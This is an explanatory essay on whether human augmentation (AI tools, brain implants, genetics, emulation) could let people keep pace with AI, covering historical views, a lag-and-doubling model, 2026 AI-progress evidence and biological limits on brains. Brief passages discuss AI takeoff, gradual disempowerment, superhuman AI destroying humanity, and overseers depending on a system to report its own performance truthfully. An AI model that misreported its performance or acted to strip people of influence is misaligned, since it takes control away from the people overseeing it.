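# Could humans keep pace with AI through gradual augmentation?

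## What keeping pace would mean

Human augmentation is any means of increasing a person's mental abilities. The term covers outside tools, such as a notebook or a chatbot, and changes to the brain itself, such as an implant or different genes. Since the 1960s, some scientists, philosophers and entrepreneurs have considered augmentation as a response to artificial intelligence (AI). If AI improves only slowly, people might improve alongside it and so remain capable and influential.

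The best-known advocate is the entrepreneur Elon Musk. In *AI as IA*, Erler and Müller (2025) summarise his argument that continued progress in AI will make people obsolete unless they radically augment themselves by merging with it. They add that the details of the merger remain much less clear. The futurist John Smart holds a gentler version, in which people have evolved together with their tools since they first picked up rocks, and coders and scientists who think with AI are the latest stage. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, announced in *Investing in Merge Labs* (January 2026) that it was funding a laboratory whose long-term mission is to bridge biological and artificial intelligence.

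Others think the project is hopeless. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superhuman AI would destroy humanity. The book's online supplement has a page titled *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, which begins with "No" and compares augmented people to cyborg horses racing the first mass-market cars. The page still supports augmenting people, because smarter humans might find a way out of the danger.

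Augmentation can take several routes:

- AI tools: a person works with software and the brain stays as it is.
- Brain-computer interfaces: a device reads signals from the brain, writes signals into it, or both. The first person with an implant from Musk's company Neuralink, Noland Arbaugh, moves a cursor by thought, as Vance reports in *The Merge*.
- Genes and other biology: parents choose or change the genome of a future child (reprogenetics), or doctors act on the brain with drugs, hormones or growth factors.
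- Replacement and emulation: artificial parts take over the brain's work bit by bit, or a computer runs a detailed software model of a particular brain (whole brain emulation).

Many philosophers would not count the first of these as enhancement. Erler and Müller give the example of a calculator, which lets a person multiply two large numbers correctly without making that person any better at mathematics. Human intelligence amplification is the narrower term for raising people's own problem-solving ability. It counts as strong when the gain is about 30 to 50 IQ points or more.

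### Ability, contribution and influence

Keeping pace with AI could mean any of three things. Humans could stay close to AI in ability, so that a person does about as well as a machine at the same mental work. They could keep contributing usefully, so that a person and an AI together do better than the AI alone. Or they could keep their influence, so that what happens in the world still depends on what people want.

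A hospital shows how far apart these goals are. Suppose that it has an AI system that reads scans for tumours and misses 4 in every 100. (The numbers are invented.)

Like the machine, one heavily augmented radiologist misses only 4 tumours in 100, so she has kept pace in ability. But if she misses the same 4 as the machine, her reading of the scans adds nothing to the machine's, and the hospital has no reason to pay for it. Her skill also doesn't give her any say in how the hospital treats its patients.

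Her colleague misses 20 tumours in 100, five times as many as the machine, but he finds 2 of the 4 that the machine misses, perhaps because he has examined the patients and the machine has only the images. Together they can miss only 2 in 100, provided they have some way of telling whose reading to trust. He therefore still contributes, even though he has fallen far behind the machine in ability. If other software decides who gets a scan and who gets an operation, he has no influence either.

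Of the three things, the hospital's trustees have only influence. They can't read a scan and would get in the way of a diagnosis, but they can switch the system off, buy another, or order that children come first, and the hospital will do as they decide.

The goals are related. Trustees who understand nothing of the system must rely on someone or something else to report its performance truthfully, and they have little real authority if the reports are wrong. But an argument for one goal is not necessarily an argument for another, and much of the disagreement about augmentation comes from confusing them.

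Tools make it especially easy to confuse keeping pace in ability with keeping pace in contribution. Anyone with access to an AI system can match its performance by copying its answers, so in this trivial sense a person with tools always keeps pace in ability, however good the AI becomes. The informative test compares the person and AI working together with the AI working alone, because it measures what the person contributes.

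### How the idea developed

Early writers mostly expected the partnership of people and machines to be temporary. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) took the title of *Man-Computer Symbiosis* from biology. The fig tree needs one particular insect to pollinate it, and the insect's larva needs the fig for food. Licklider recorded his own working hours in 1957 and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went into getting ready to think. He spent hours plotting graphs whose meaning was obvious once he had plotted them. In the partnership he proposed, a machine would do that preparation, while people would set the goals, frame the hypotheses and judge the results. Licklider admitted that he had studied only himself, but his record gave a concrete reason to expect a person working with a machine to do better than a person alone.

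Licklider did not expect the symbiosis between people and computers to last. He was willing to concede "dominance in the distant future of cerebration to machines alone", and he wrote that people would supply the goals "at least in the early years". A study group on Air Force research had guessed that machines would do little militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. He reckoned that this left five years to develop the symbiosis and 15 to use it, though he allowed that the 15 might be 10 or 500. In *Licklider 1960*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2023) reads him as treating augmentation as a stage on the way to full automation, but one long enough to be worth thinking through. Licklider hoped people would contribute during an interim of unknown length, but he made no promise about their abilities.

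Five years later the statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, described how the interim might end. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and said it would leave human intelligence far behind. Until then, he thought, people and machines working very closely together might achieve the best intellectual feats. His example was chess, where the machine's speed and accuracy would complement the human's imagination. But he added that much of the imagination in chess can be reduced to routine, so the human might contribute less even there.

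Good also wrote that building a machine with only ordinary human intellect would be uneconomical, but that anyone who could build one could fairly probably build an ultraintelligent machine for about double the cost. He did not explain how he arrived at the factor of two. If he was right, machines would surpass human intelligence soon after matching it, and people would have almost no time to adapt.

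*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) presents amplifying humans and building AI as rival routes to superhuman intelligence. Vinge listed four ways it might arise: computers that wake up, large networks that wake up together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. He called the approach through networks and interfaces intelligence amplification, and thought it very likely a "much easier road" than pure AI. He reasoned that evolution had already solved the hardest problems in humans, so building on that should be simpler than working out what we are and then constructing a machine that is all of that. One project he proposed was letting human-computer teams enter chess tournaments.

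So far, events have gone against Vinge's view that amplifying human intelligence would be easier than building AI. Developers built very capable AI by training large networks on data, without first working out what human minds are, while brain implants are still meant mainly to restore lost functions. His conclusion about safety has held up better. He had hoped to find that amplification was safer than AI, but reported that he could not. He wrote that amplifying individuals might create "a rather sinister elite", and that humans have an evolved taste for deadly competition that a machine built from scratch might lack.

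The most optimistic of these forecasts is *Life Before Earth* (2013), in which the geneticist Alexei Sharov and the theoretical biologist Richard Gordon suggested that an "organic singularity" might arrive before the technological one. Genetic manipulation, growth factors and hormones during development could give people more neurons with better connections, and brain-computer interfaces could help further. They expected AI to join with human minds rather than replace them. Their main argument was that civilisation as a whole doubles in complexity only about every 20 years, judging by scientific publications (15 years) and patents (25), even though computing and a few other technologies had been doubling in power about every year.

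I think this is weak support for the hope.

 

People or machines can write papers and patents, so a steady count would not show that people were keeping up. Sharov and Gordon also wrongly predicted that further progress in computing would be less revolutionary than in the previous three decades. When they wrote that humans control the resources and would not let technical agents take over, they assumed that people would keep their influence, which is one of the points in dispute.

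### Four outcomes

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers asked what place humans could have in a world with much smarter machines. He used "AI+" for a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. He saw four options for humans alongside such systems.

Chalmers considered isolation, inferiority and integration as alternatives to extinction. In isolation, humans would have little or no contact with the machines, and one side or the other might live in a virtual world. He compared this to a country that cuts itself off from progress elsewhere. Under inferiority, humans would share a world with the machines as lesser beings. He doubted that this would work, because the machines would run so much faster, and thought it would make human lives less significant in any case. That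 left integration, in which people become superintelligent themselves. He added that matching the machines in the long run would probably mean giving up the biological brain altogether.

Chalmers prefers integration because he wants humans to be the machines' peers, which is a goal about ability. His list of options has no separate category for people like hospital trustees, who are less skilled than the doctors but still in charge. Someone who cares mainly about influence might find a version of his third option, inferiority, quite acceptable.

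People could also stop wanting to keep pace. Musk long used the phrase "biological bootloader" to warn that humanity might be only the small starter program for machine intelligence. By October 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026), he was saying that this role could count as success if superintelligence spread beyond Earth, though he remained concerned about AI safety.

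### Slow takeoff, and where AI stands

The hopeful argument that humans could keep pace depends on a slow takeoff, in which AI takes many years or decades to go from human-level to far superhuman. In a fast takeoff, this might take months or less. A takeoff could be slow because the engineering is difficult or because people choose to slow it down. Chalmers sketched a "cautious intelligence explosion" in which designers give the first systems a strong aversion to creating successors, study them, and only then decide whether to go on. He called this very far from foolproof.

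As of December 2026, AI systems do better than most people at many mental tasks and better than the best specialists at some. They often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies, do a growing share of the research there, and have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. In Chalmers's terms, AI+ has arrived in some areas. The blog post *BCIs and the ecosystem of modular minds* argues that the world is in a slow takeoff and arguably has been for some years. That may be right about the years so far, but it does not settle how long the rest of the takeoff will last. Either way, augmentation would have to start working now for humans to keep pace.

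### The argument in four premises

Put in its strongest form, the case for keeping pace through gradual augmentation has four premises:

1. AI improves slowly.
2. Augmentation improves about as fast.
3. The brain has room to improve.
4. Enough people get the improvements in time.

Premise 1 is about what AI can do, not how quickly businesses adopt it. If AI raced ahead in the laboratory, the premise would be false even if the economy barely changed.

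The best reason to believe premise 2 is that AI can speed up work on augmentation. OpenAI expects AI to accelerate the bioengineering, neuroscience and device engineering at Merge Labs, and if that happens widely, progress in AI would also speed up improvements in people. But augmentation research could also speed up AI. *If Anyone Builds It* raises the possibility that a partial understanding of how brains store knowledge would inspire AI researchers before biologists could use it in people. Which effect is larger is an important empirical question.

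Premise 3 would fail if there were a low biological limit on mental performance, set by the materials, energy use, size or development of a living brain. A person could pass that limit only by leaving the living brain behind, and then what had kept pace might no longer be the human.

Premise 4 concerns the delivery lag, the time between designing an improvement to human minds and having adults who think with it. The equivalent lag for software may be weeks, but a genetic improvement requires waiting for a child to grow up. An embryo that parents select in December 2026 will be a twenty-year-old in 2047.

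If all four premises hold, people stay close to AI in ability. People could contribute with less ability than that, since the weaker radiologist was useful while far behind the machine. The premises do not imply that people would keep their influence. Governments and companies could come to depend less and less on human work and consent, a process known as gradual disempowerment, even while people were getting smarter. If the improvements reached only a few people, those few might keep pace with the machines while everyone else lost influence to this elite, as Vinge's reviewer feared.

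## How the gap between AI and humans opens or stays closed

Whether people could keep pace with AI in ability depends on how fast AI improves and how fast improved human minds arrive. A simple model illustrates how the two rates interact, but its numbers are invented, and nobody has a unit that measures human and machine ability on one scale.

### A race with a delay

In a simple model, people and AI start with equal ability, set at level 1, and AI ability then doubles every D years. If D is 5, AI reaches 2 after five years, 4 after ten and 16 after twenty.

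Now suppose that augmentation research goes just as well. At every moment, the best design for a human mind would make anyone who had it exactly as able as the best AI. That is a generous assumption, but people can't think with a design that is still on paper. With a delivery lag of L years, the adults at work today have the design of L years ago, and they are as able as the AI of L years ago. AI has doubled L/D times since then, which leaves people at

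2^(−L/D)

of the AI level.

If AI's level doubles every five years (D = 5), it doubles four times during a lag of 20 years, which is roughly the lag of a genetic improvement. People are then at 1/16 of AI's level. With a lag of one year, they are at 0.87 of its level, which most people would probably count as keeping pace.

In the long-lag case, the gap opens over the first twenty years, when AI climbs from 1 to 16 and nobody has any improvement. Then the first improved adults start work, both sides double every five years, and people stay at 1/16 of AI's level. So a delay on its own leaves people at a fixed fraction of AI's level rather than a shrinking one.

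Unequal growth rates are worse in the long run than a lag. Suppose humans and AI both start at 1, but augmentation doubles human ability every ten years while AI still doubles every five. After ten years humans are at 2 and AI is at 4. After fifty years humans are at 32 and AI is at 1,024, and the ratio of human to AI ability keeps halving every decade.

Suppose biology limits a living brain to improving by a factor of M. Even with no lag and equal growth rates, people could match AI only until it reached M times its starting level, which takes log2(M) doublings. If M is 8, that is three doublings, which take 15 years when D is 5 years and 18 months when D is half a year. Doubling M adds only one doubling time, so even a brain that could improve a thousandfold would keep up for only about five years if AI doubled every six months.

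| AI ability doubles every | Human share of the AI level, 20-year lag | Human share of the AI level, 1-year lag | Longest parity if M = 8 and there is no lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1/16 | 0.87 | 15 years |
| 2 years | about 1/1,000 | 0.71 | 6 years |
| 6 months | about one trillionth | 1/4 | 18 months |

The two lag columns ignore the ceiling. If both limits apply, with a 20-year lag, D = 5 and M = 8, people reach the ceiling after 35 years, when AI is at 128. Their share shrinks from then on.

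### Why one number is not enough

The table's figure of a trillionth is suspect because it isn't clear what it would mean for a person to have a trillionth, or even half, of a machine's ability.

A deeper problem is that a single number can't represent ability. Using one implies that whoever is ahead is ahead at every task, so people at 1/16 of the AI level have nothing to add. Real AI systems are much more uneven. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind the 167 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, a weaker model overall. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, found that the later Claude Fable 5.2 was often as good as a human expert but well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

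The unevenness is clearest in whole jobs. The Remote Labor Index measures how often an AI agent can finish a real freelance project, such as an architectural drawing or an animation, to a standard a paying client would accept. The best agent managed 2.5 per cent of projects when the test came out. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 later managed 15.8 per cent, but the human's work was still better on more than four projects in five. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six newer models real tasks from a research organisation, and none met the organisation's standard for employees.

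So people could fall far behind on most tasks and still contribute on the rest, as the weaker radiologist did. The model can't represent this, and it also leaves out influence.

The formula also has only one lag, L, although each route has its own. For any route, L is the lag for the first recipients. Most people will wait longer, so the average person's share is lower than the formula implies. The starting point is also favorable to humans, since AI is already ahead of most people at many mental tasks.

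Whatever units we use to measure skill, people who lag AI by 20 years are at best where AI was 20 years earlier. This follows from the delay alone, and it holds for any skill in which both sides improve.

### How fast AI is improving

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. A single test can't measure further progress once the best models get nearly everything right, so a combined score allows comparisons over longer periods. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The best score has since risen at a roughly steady 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 137 in September 2024 and Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026.

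Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on its release on 9 November 2026, five points above the previous record. A line rising 14 points a year from o1-mini's score would have reached about 167 by then, so the score came roughly half a year ahead of that trend. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, called the jump notable but pointed out that it was only one data point.

Evidence from inside Anthropic also points to acceleration. Staff of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, worked at the company for eleven weeks and published their findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They looked at Anthropic's own version of the index, which includes models that the company has not released. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores have risen 1.9 times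 as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the current speed-up.

That estimate deserves some caution, because the speed-up fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Another is that its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. Outsiders can't determine the cause, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Still, the speed-up was larger than some close observers had expected. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

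If AI speeds up its own development, D is not a constant. It shrinks. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, tried to work out how much help the researchers must be getting. Her argument in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) goes roughly as follows:

1. Progress in AI comes partly from better methods and partly from more computing power for training. If better methods alone explain a doubling of the overall pace, methods must be improving more than twice as fast as before. She allows for two to three times.
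2. Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and also computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, and the computing power stays the same, the pace rises only with the square root of labour. A pace two to three times as fast then needs four to nine times the labour.
3. Researchers use up the easy ideas first, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. Her rough total is ten times.

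Anthropic staff informally report a figure of about twelve. Cotra adds that a naive extrapolation, in which each speed-up causes the next, leads to superintelligence within a year. Her estimate depends on a very simple formula and on a report whose main evidence is missing, but it doesn't require a new discovery.

The index can be used to estimate D, though the estimate may not be reliable. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly matched one doubling of METR's "time horizon". That is the length of software task, in hours of a human expert's work, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. At 14 points a year, the time horizon would double about every four months. If D were four months, people whose brains had room for an eightfold improvement would keep up for about a year.

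When an AI's time horizon doubles, its ability does not necessarily double. A programmer who can finish eight-hour jobs may just be better at noticing her own errors than one who gets stuck after four hours.

Index points can't be converted into human ability, because Epoch AI set the scale using two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, rather than people. Epoch AI describes absolute scores as meaningless by themselves, so they are useful only for comparison. A rise from 100 to 110 should be about as impressive as one from 140 to 150, and a steeper trend line means faster progress. An IQ point describes where someone stands among other people, so a gain of 14 index points a year can't be compared with a gain of 30 IQ points from augmentation.

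The index doesn't reliably rank models for practical work. GPT-5.5 scored about a point higher than Claude Opus 4.8, well within the margin of error, but the Center for AI Safety found that GPT-5.5 completed fewer freelance projects, 6.3 per cent against 8.3. But the index does show that AI progress has not slowed since 2024, and has probably sped up.

### What forecasters expect

Many forecasters nevertheless expect the most important milestone, artificial general intelligence, to be decades away. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a survey of AI experts and of superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. Under the survey's demanding definition, a commercially available system would have to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical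 tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the median expert's date for that agreement was 2050, with a one-in-four chance of 2039 or earlier and a one-in-four chance of later than 2065. The median superforecaster's date was 2047.

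These dates and the index can both be right. Progress on tests may be very fast while some ordinary office job remains hard to automate for years, and under this definition one such job would be enough to delay the milestone. But there are reasons to think the panel's dates are too late. The panel answered in April and May 2026, before the autumn's results. It also forecast METR's time horizon at an 80 per cent success rate, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. The panel's year-end forecast for software was therefore nearly reached within weeks, though AI has moved fastest in software.

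Whether augmentation could keep pace depends more on which AI forecast is right than on almost anything else. A child from an embryo selected in December 2026 would be grown up by the superforecasters' median date, only about 12 by the experts' early-quartile date, and still a baby if Cotra's extrapolation is right.

### Could AI speed up augmentation as well?

Defenders of the hopeful view can reply that the same AI that pulls ahead will also help to improve people. Their argument doesn't require anyone to build AI faster, since advanced AI is coming anyway and brain scientists may as well use it.

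Bogaart and colleagues report that biologists now acknowledge using language models almost as often as specialised AI tools such as AlphaFold, mainly for reading the literature, writing and programming. AI is also getting better at designing proteins. *OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt to lab* (Linford, 2026) reports OpenAI's announcement that GPT-6.2 had helped to design 322 proteins that a laboratory then made and tested. Of these, 35 attached to their targets. This 11 per cent hit rate is useful because a laboratory can easily test a few hundred candidates. But laboratory tests were still needed to identify the 35, and a protein that attaches to its target in a dish is still a long way from a safe treatment for the brain.

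How much this helps depends on which stages take the most time. A new brain implant might need four years of design, seven years of patient testing, and one year of data analysis (these numbers are also invented). If AI makes the design and analysis ten times faster, those five years shrink to six months, and the project takes seven and a half years instead of twelve. Even if AI did that work instantly, the patient testing would still take seven years.

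The seven years are hard to shorten because surgeons have to operate, patients have to heal, and some side effects can take years to appear. Genetic changes take even longer to test, since a child has to grow up before researchers can tell how they think as an adult. Better simulations might let scientists skip some of the testing, but they would first need trials to show that the simulations predict what happens in people.

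AI could help more by reducing failures. If one implant design in ten passes its trial, scientists will run ten trials on average before one succeeds. If AI picks better designs and five in ten pass, they will need only two. If trials run one after another and each still takes seven years, the average wait falls from 70 years to 14. This is the best version of the reply, and AI could plausibly bring forward the first strong augmentation by decades. Scientists who can afford to test all ten designs at once would gain much less time.

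Even so, people could get augmentations sooner and still fall further behind AI. In the model, the human share depends only on L/D, the number of times AI doubles during the lag. Suppose AI cuts the lag from 20 years to 14, and its help with AI research also halves D from 5 years to 2.5. Then AI doubles 5.6 times during the lag instead of four, and people drop from 1/16 of the AI level to about 1/48. For people to hold their position, the lag would have to shrink by the same proportion as D.

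Augmentation that involves surgery or children seems unlikely to keep pace with AI. AI researchers run their experiments on computers and don't have to wait for patients, yet Cotra estimates that about ten times the labour has only doubled the overall pace of their work. Experiments on living people slow research down more. New AI tools are the exception, because they need no trials and reach their users almost at once.

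An AI that could transform neuroscience would have to be better at it than most neuroscientists, so people would already have lost parity in that field by the time the AI gave its best help with augmentation. They might catch up later, but only if AI stopped improving or slowed down a great deal.

### Horses and cars

*If Anyone Builds It* imagines cyborg horses, built with 1908 technology, competing with Ford's new Model T. A cyborg horse that matches the fastest racing car is possible in principle. But nobody would build one before the racing car or at around the same time, even with a head start of two to twenty years on the first mass-market car. The analogy is about timing, so it would hold even if biological bodies could be improved without limit.

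This order makes good engineering sense. A motor small and strong enough to drive a horse's legs can be fitted to a cart much more easily, because a cart has no immune system and doesn't need to eat. Similarly, a chip that did useful thinking inside a skull could do it in a data centre, with more power and no surgery. *If Anyone Builds It* asks what a person would gain by downloading experiences and controlling ten computers by thought if an AI could do this ten thousand times faster with a million computers.

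This reasoning fits implants better than genes. Breeders can produce a faster horse without learning anything about motors, and similarly, a genetic change that improved people's reasoning might be no use for improving a machine. The stronger objection to genetic routes is how long they take to deliver results.

The analogy is weaker in other respects. It contains no numbers, so it doesn't separate a two-year takeoff from a sixty-year one, and the hopeful argument was always about the longer one. It also reduces the contest to a single measure. A good racehorse could roughly match a Model T over a short sprint, but the car won because it didn't tire and cost nothing to feed when idle. Horses stayed useful where there were no roads. People might likewise remain useful at particular tasks after AI overtakes them overall, though perhaps not for long, since fewer such tasks remain as AI improves.

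Most importantly, horses never had any influence over cars. People designed and owned the cars and set the speed limits. Those who had travelled on horseback learned to drive and kept deciding where to go, even though cars were much faster than they were. The analogy is good evidence that augmented people would lose a race in ability against unrestrained AI, but poor evidence that they would lose their influence, unless AI differs from cars in a way that affects whether people stay in control. It may well, because an AI agent can decide for itself what to do.

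## What limits a biological brain

The race model reduced the brain's room for improvement to one invented number, M. Nobody has measured the real value, but biologists know a good deal about what limits neurons, and some of these limits would be much easier to change than others.

### Energy and heat

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, roughly what a small laptop uses. According to Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, the brain makes up 2 per cent of the body's weight but uses 20 per cent of the energy the body uses at rest. A resting body therefore runs on about 100 watts.

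A brain built in the same way with eight times as many neurons would need about 160 watts, more than the entire body uses now. A person with that brain would need about 5,000 kilocalories a day while lying still, instead of about 2,100. The brain would also be harder to cool, because it would produce eight times the heat, which the blood would have to carry away, while a head twice as wide has only four times the surface. AI developers face no comparable limit on power. A 100-megawatt data centre uses as much power as five million brains.

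The laws of physics would allow a 20-watt brain to do far more than ours does. Any device that erases one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. This minimum, called the Landauer limit, is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. *Necessary conditions for a self-reading loop* (2026) calculates that, at this limit, 20 watts could rewrite 6.7 × 10²¹ bits per second, or 78 billion per neuron.

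Estimates of how close real brains come to this minimum differ enormously. *Brain activity and cognition* cites measurements by the neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and colleagues, who found that a blowfly spends about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules on each bit of visual information, 17 million times the Landauer limit. But *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain* estimates that the human brain is 79 per cent efficient, using about 3 watts for computing and communication that require at least 2.37.

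The two estimates use different definitions of information. Laughlin's team counted what the fly's cells transmit about what the fly sees. The 79 per cent estimate comes from a model in which each new stretch of electrical activity erases all the information in the previous one. A minimum of 2.37 watts implies that every neuron erases about 9 billion bits per second, but *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) puts the output of a typical neuron in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, at about ten bits per second. The 79 per cent figure is therefore poor evidence that the brain has no room left to improve.

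### Noise and firing rate

Shrinking neurons would let more of them fit into the same skull. Humans already benefit from small neurons, with 86 billion in a brain weighing 1.4 kilograms. According to Scientific American, a rodent brain with that many would weigh 45 kilograms, because rodent neurons get larger as the brain does.

Noise soon limits further shrinking. A neuron sends its signals as brief electrical pulses, or spikes, along a thin fibre called an axon. Protein gates in the cell's membrane, called ion channels, produce the spike by letting charged atoms through. The gates are so small that ordinary thermal vibration can flip them open. This hardly matters in a thick axon, which has so many gates that one opening by chance has little effect. Laughlin and his colleagues calculated that in an axon 150 to 200 nanometres wide, a single chance opening can set off a false spike. The brain's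 thinnest axons probably already produce about six false spikes a second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than a hundred. Stiffer gates would flip open by chance less often, but the cell would need more energy to work them.

Neurons are also slow. A spike lasts about a millisecond and the cell then needs a moment to recover, so even a fast neuron can fire only hundreds of times a second. Most neurons in the cortex average just a few spikes a second, mainly because sending signals takes so much energy, about four fifths of what the cortex uses. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites a more extreme estimate, that communication between neurons in the human cortex uses 35 times as much energy as computation.

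A computer chip can switch billions of times a second. Brain cells are slower, but the brain makes up for some of the difference by using billions of them at once. This works well for recognising a face, where many cells can each handle a small part of the image, but it helps less with a long calculation in which each step depends on the result of the one before.

### Distance and wiring

The human brain is about 15 centimetres long. At 100 metres per second, close to the top speed of any axon, a signal takes 1.5 milliseconds to cross it. Light in an optical fibre covers the same distance in about 0.75 nanoseconds, two million times faster. In 1.5 milliseconds the light would travel 300 kilometres, so computers in cities that far apart can exchange signals as quickly as the front and back of one brain. Most of the brain's axons are much slower than 100 metres per second. At 10 metres per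 second, the crossing takes 15 milliseconds.

A thicker axon carries signals faster, but it takes up more space and uses more energy. Vijay Balasubramanian, a physicist who studies how neurons encode information, told Scientific American that doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and makes its signals only about 40 per cent faster.

This makes large brains hard to connect. Doubling a brain's length, width and height would give it eight times the volume and eight times as many neurons. Signals would have twice as far to go, so they would need to travel twice as fast to arrive in the same time. Doubling an axon's width makes its signals only 40 per cent faster, so the axon would have to be four times as wide. With 16 times the cross-section and twice the length, each axon would fill 32 times the space, while the brain would have only eight times the volume.

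Many long axons have a fatty sheath called myelin, and in these axons signal speed rises roughly in proportion to width. Doubling the speed therefore takes only twice the width, but an axon that is also twice as long fills eight times the space. Even with myelin, the larger brain has room for only as many fast long-distance axons as the smaller one, although it has eight times as many neurons to connect.

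White matter, which is mostly wiring (sheathed axons), fills about a tenth of a rodent's brain and half of a human's, according to *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who argues for making people much more intelligent. Larger mammals need less wiring than they otherwise would because their cortex is divided into specialised areas with fewer direct links between them. A cow's brain is more than 100 times the size of a mouse's, but cows don't seem any smarter.

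The long links appear to matter for intelligence. Emiliano Santarnecchi of Harvard Medical School scanned people's brains and found that those with shorter paths between brain areas tended to have higher IQs. This correlation doesn't show that adding links would make anyone smarter, but it suggests that saving on wiring limits intelligence.

Delay need not grow in proportion to brain size. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, points out that brain rhythms have almost the same timing in mammals whose brains differ several thousandfold in volume. One explanation is that a small number of very thick axons keep distant regions synchronised. Humans clearly gained from having more neurons than other great apes, which have 20 to 40 billion, and a somewhat larger human brain might well be better. Laughlin doubts that brains face a hard limit like the speed of light, and expects diminishing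 returns instead.

### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, reviewed most of a century of measurements of information throughput in whole people instead of single cells. Throughput is the rate at which a person turns information into choices that affect a task. It is measured in bits per second, where a bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Across very different activities, the rate was about 10 bits per second.

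Their main example is typing. A very fast typist copying a manuscript manages 120 words a minute. At five letters a word, that is ten keystrokes a second. If all 26 letters were equally likely, each keystroke would carry 4.7 bits, but English is predictable. Anyone who has read "elephan" knows what comes next, so the final letter carries almost no information. Over ordinary text a letter carries about one bit on average, which gives

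2 words per second × 5 letters × 1 bit = 10 bits per second.

Meister also explained the result to The Transmitter by saying that the typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second. Ten yes-or-no questions are enough to pick out one of them, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

Slow fingers can't explain the figure. When expert typists copy random letters, which carry more information each, their speed drops sharply. People are about as slow when they only have to look. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without seeing it. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so memorizing one means absorbing about 65 bits. A recent record holder studied the cube for 5.5 seconds, a rate of about 12 bits per second.

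| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 11.8 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

People take in far more information through their senses than they act on. Each cone cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, and one eye has 6 million cones, so together they can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second. Zheng and Meister round this to 10⁹, which is 100 million times the 10 bits per second they give for human behaviour.

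As the table shows, the figure of ten bits per second is only a rough average, and it depends on how researchers count. An earlier study of 17 languages put speech at 39 bits per second. Bergey and DeDeo (2024), in *From "um" to "yeah"*, used a language model to estimate how predictable each word was from the half-minute or so of conversation before it. "Protein" is a rare word, for example, but it is not very surprising in a sentence about eating fish. Counting only the information that listeners couldn't predict from this context, they got 13 bits per second. This was the average for relaxed conversation, so people may be able to go faster. Lam and Zénon (2021), in *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, also challenged the idea of a constant rate. When people followed a moving target, they corrected their errors at a higher rate as the task got harder.

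The most serious objection is that the measure leaves out most of what a nervous system does. A typist also sits upright, breathes and guides ten fingers, but none of this counts because it doesn't change the text. Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants, roughly estimated that posture alone takes about 465 bits per second to describe, based on 14 groups of joints, each in one of ten positions, recorded ten times a second. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that including the unconscious signals for standing and walking would give "a vastly higher bit rate". In a published comment, which Xie and Alanwar summarise, Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski argue that controlling movement occupies most of the neurons in the central nervous system.

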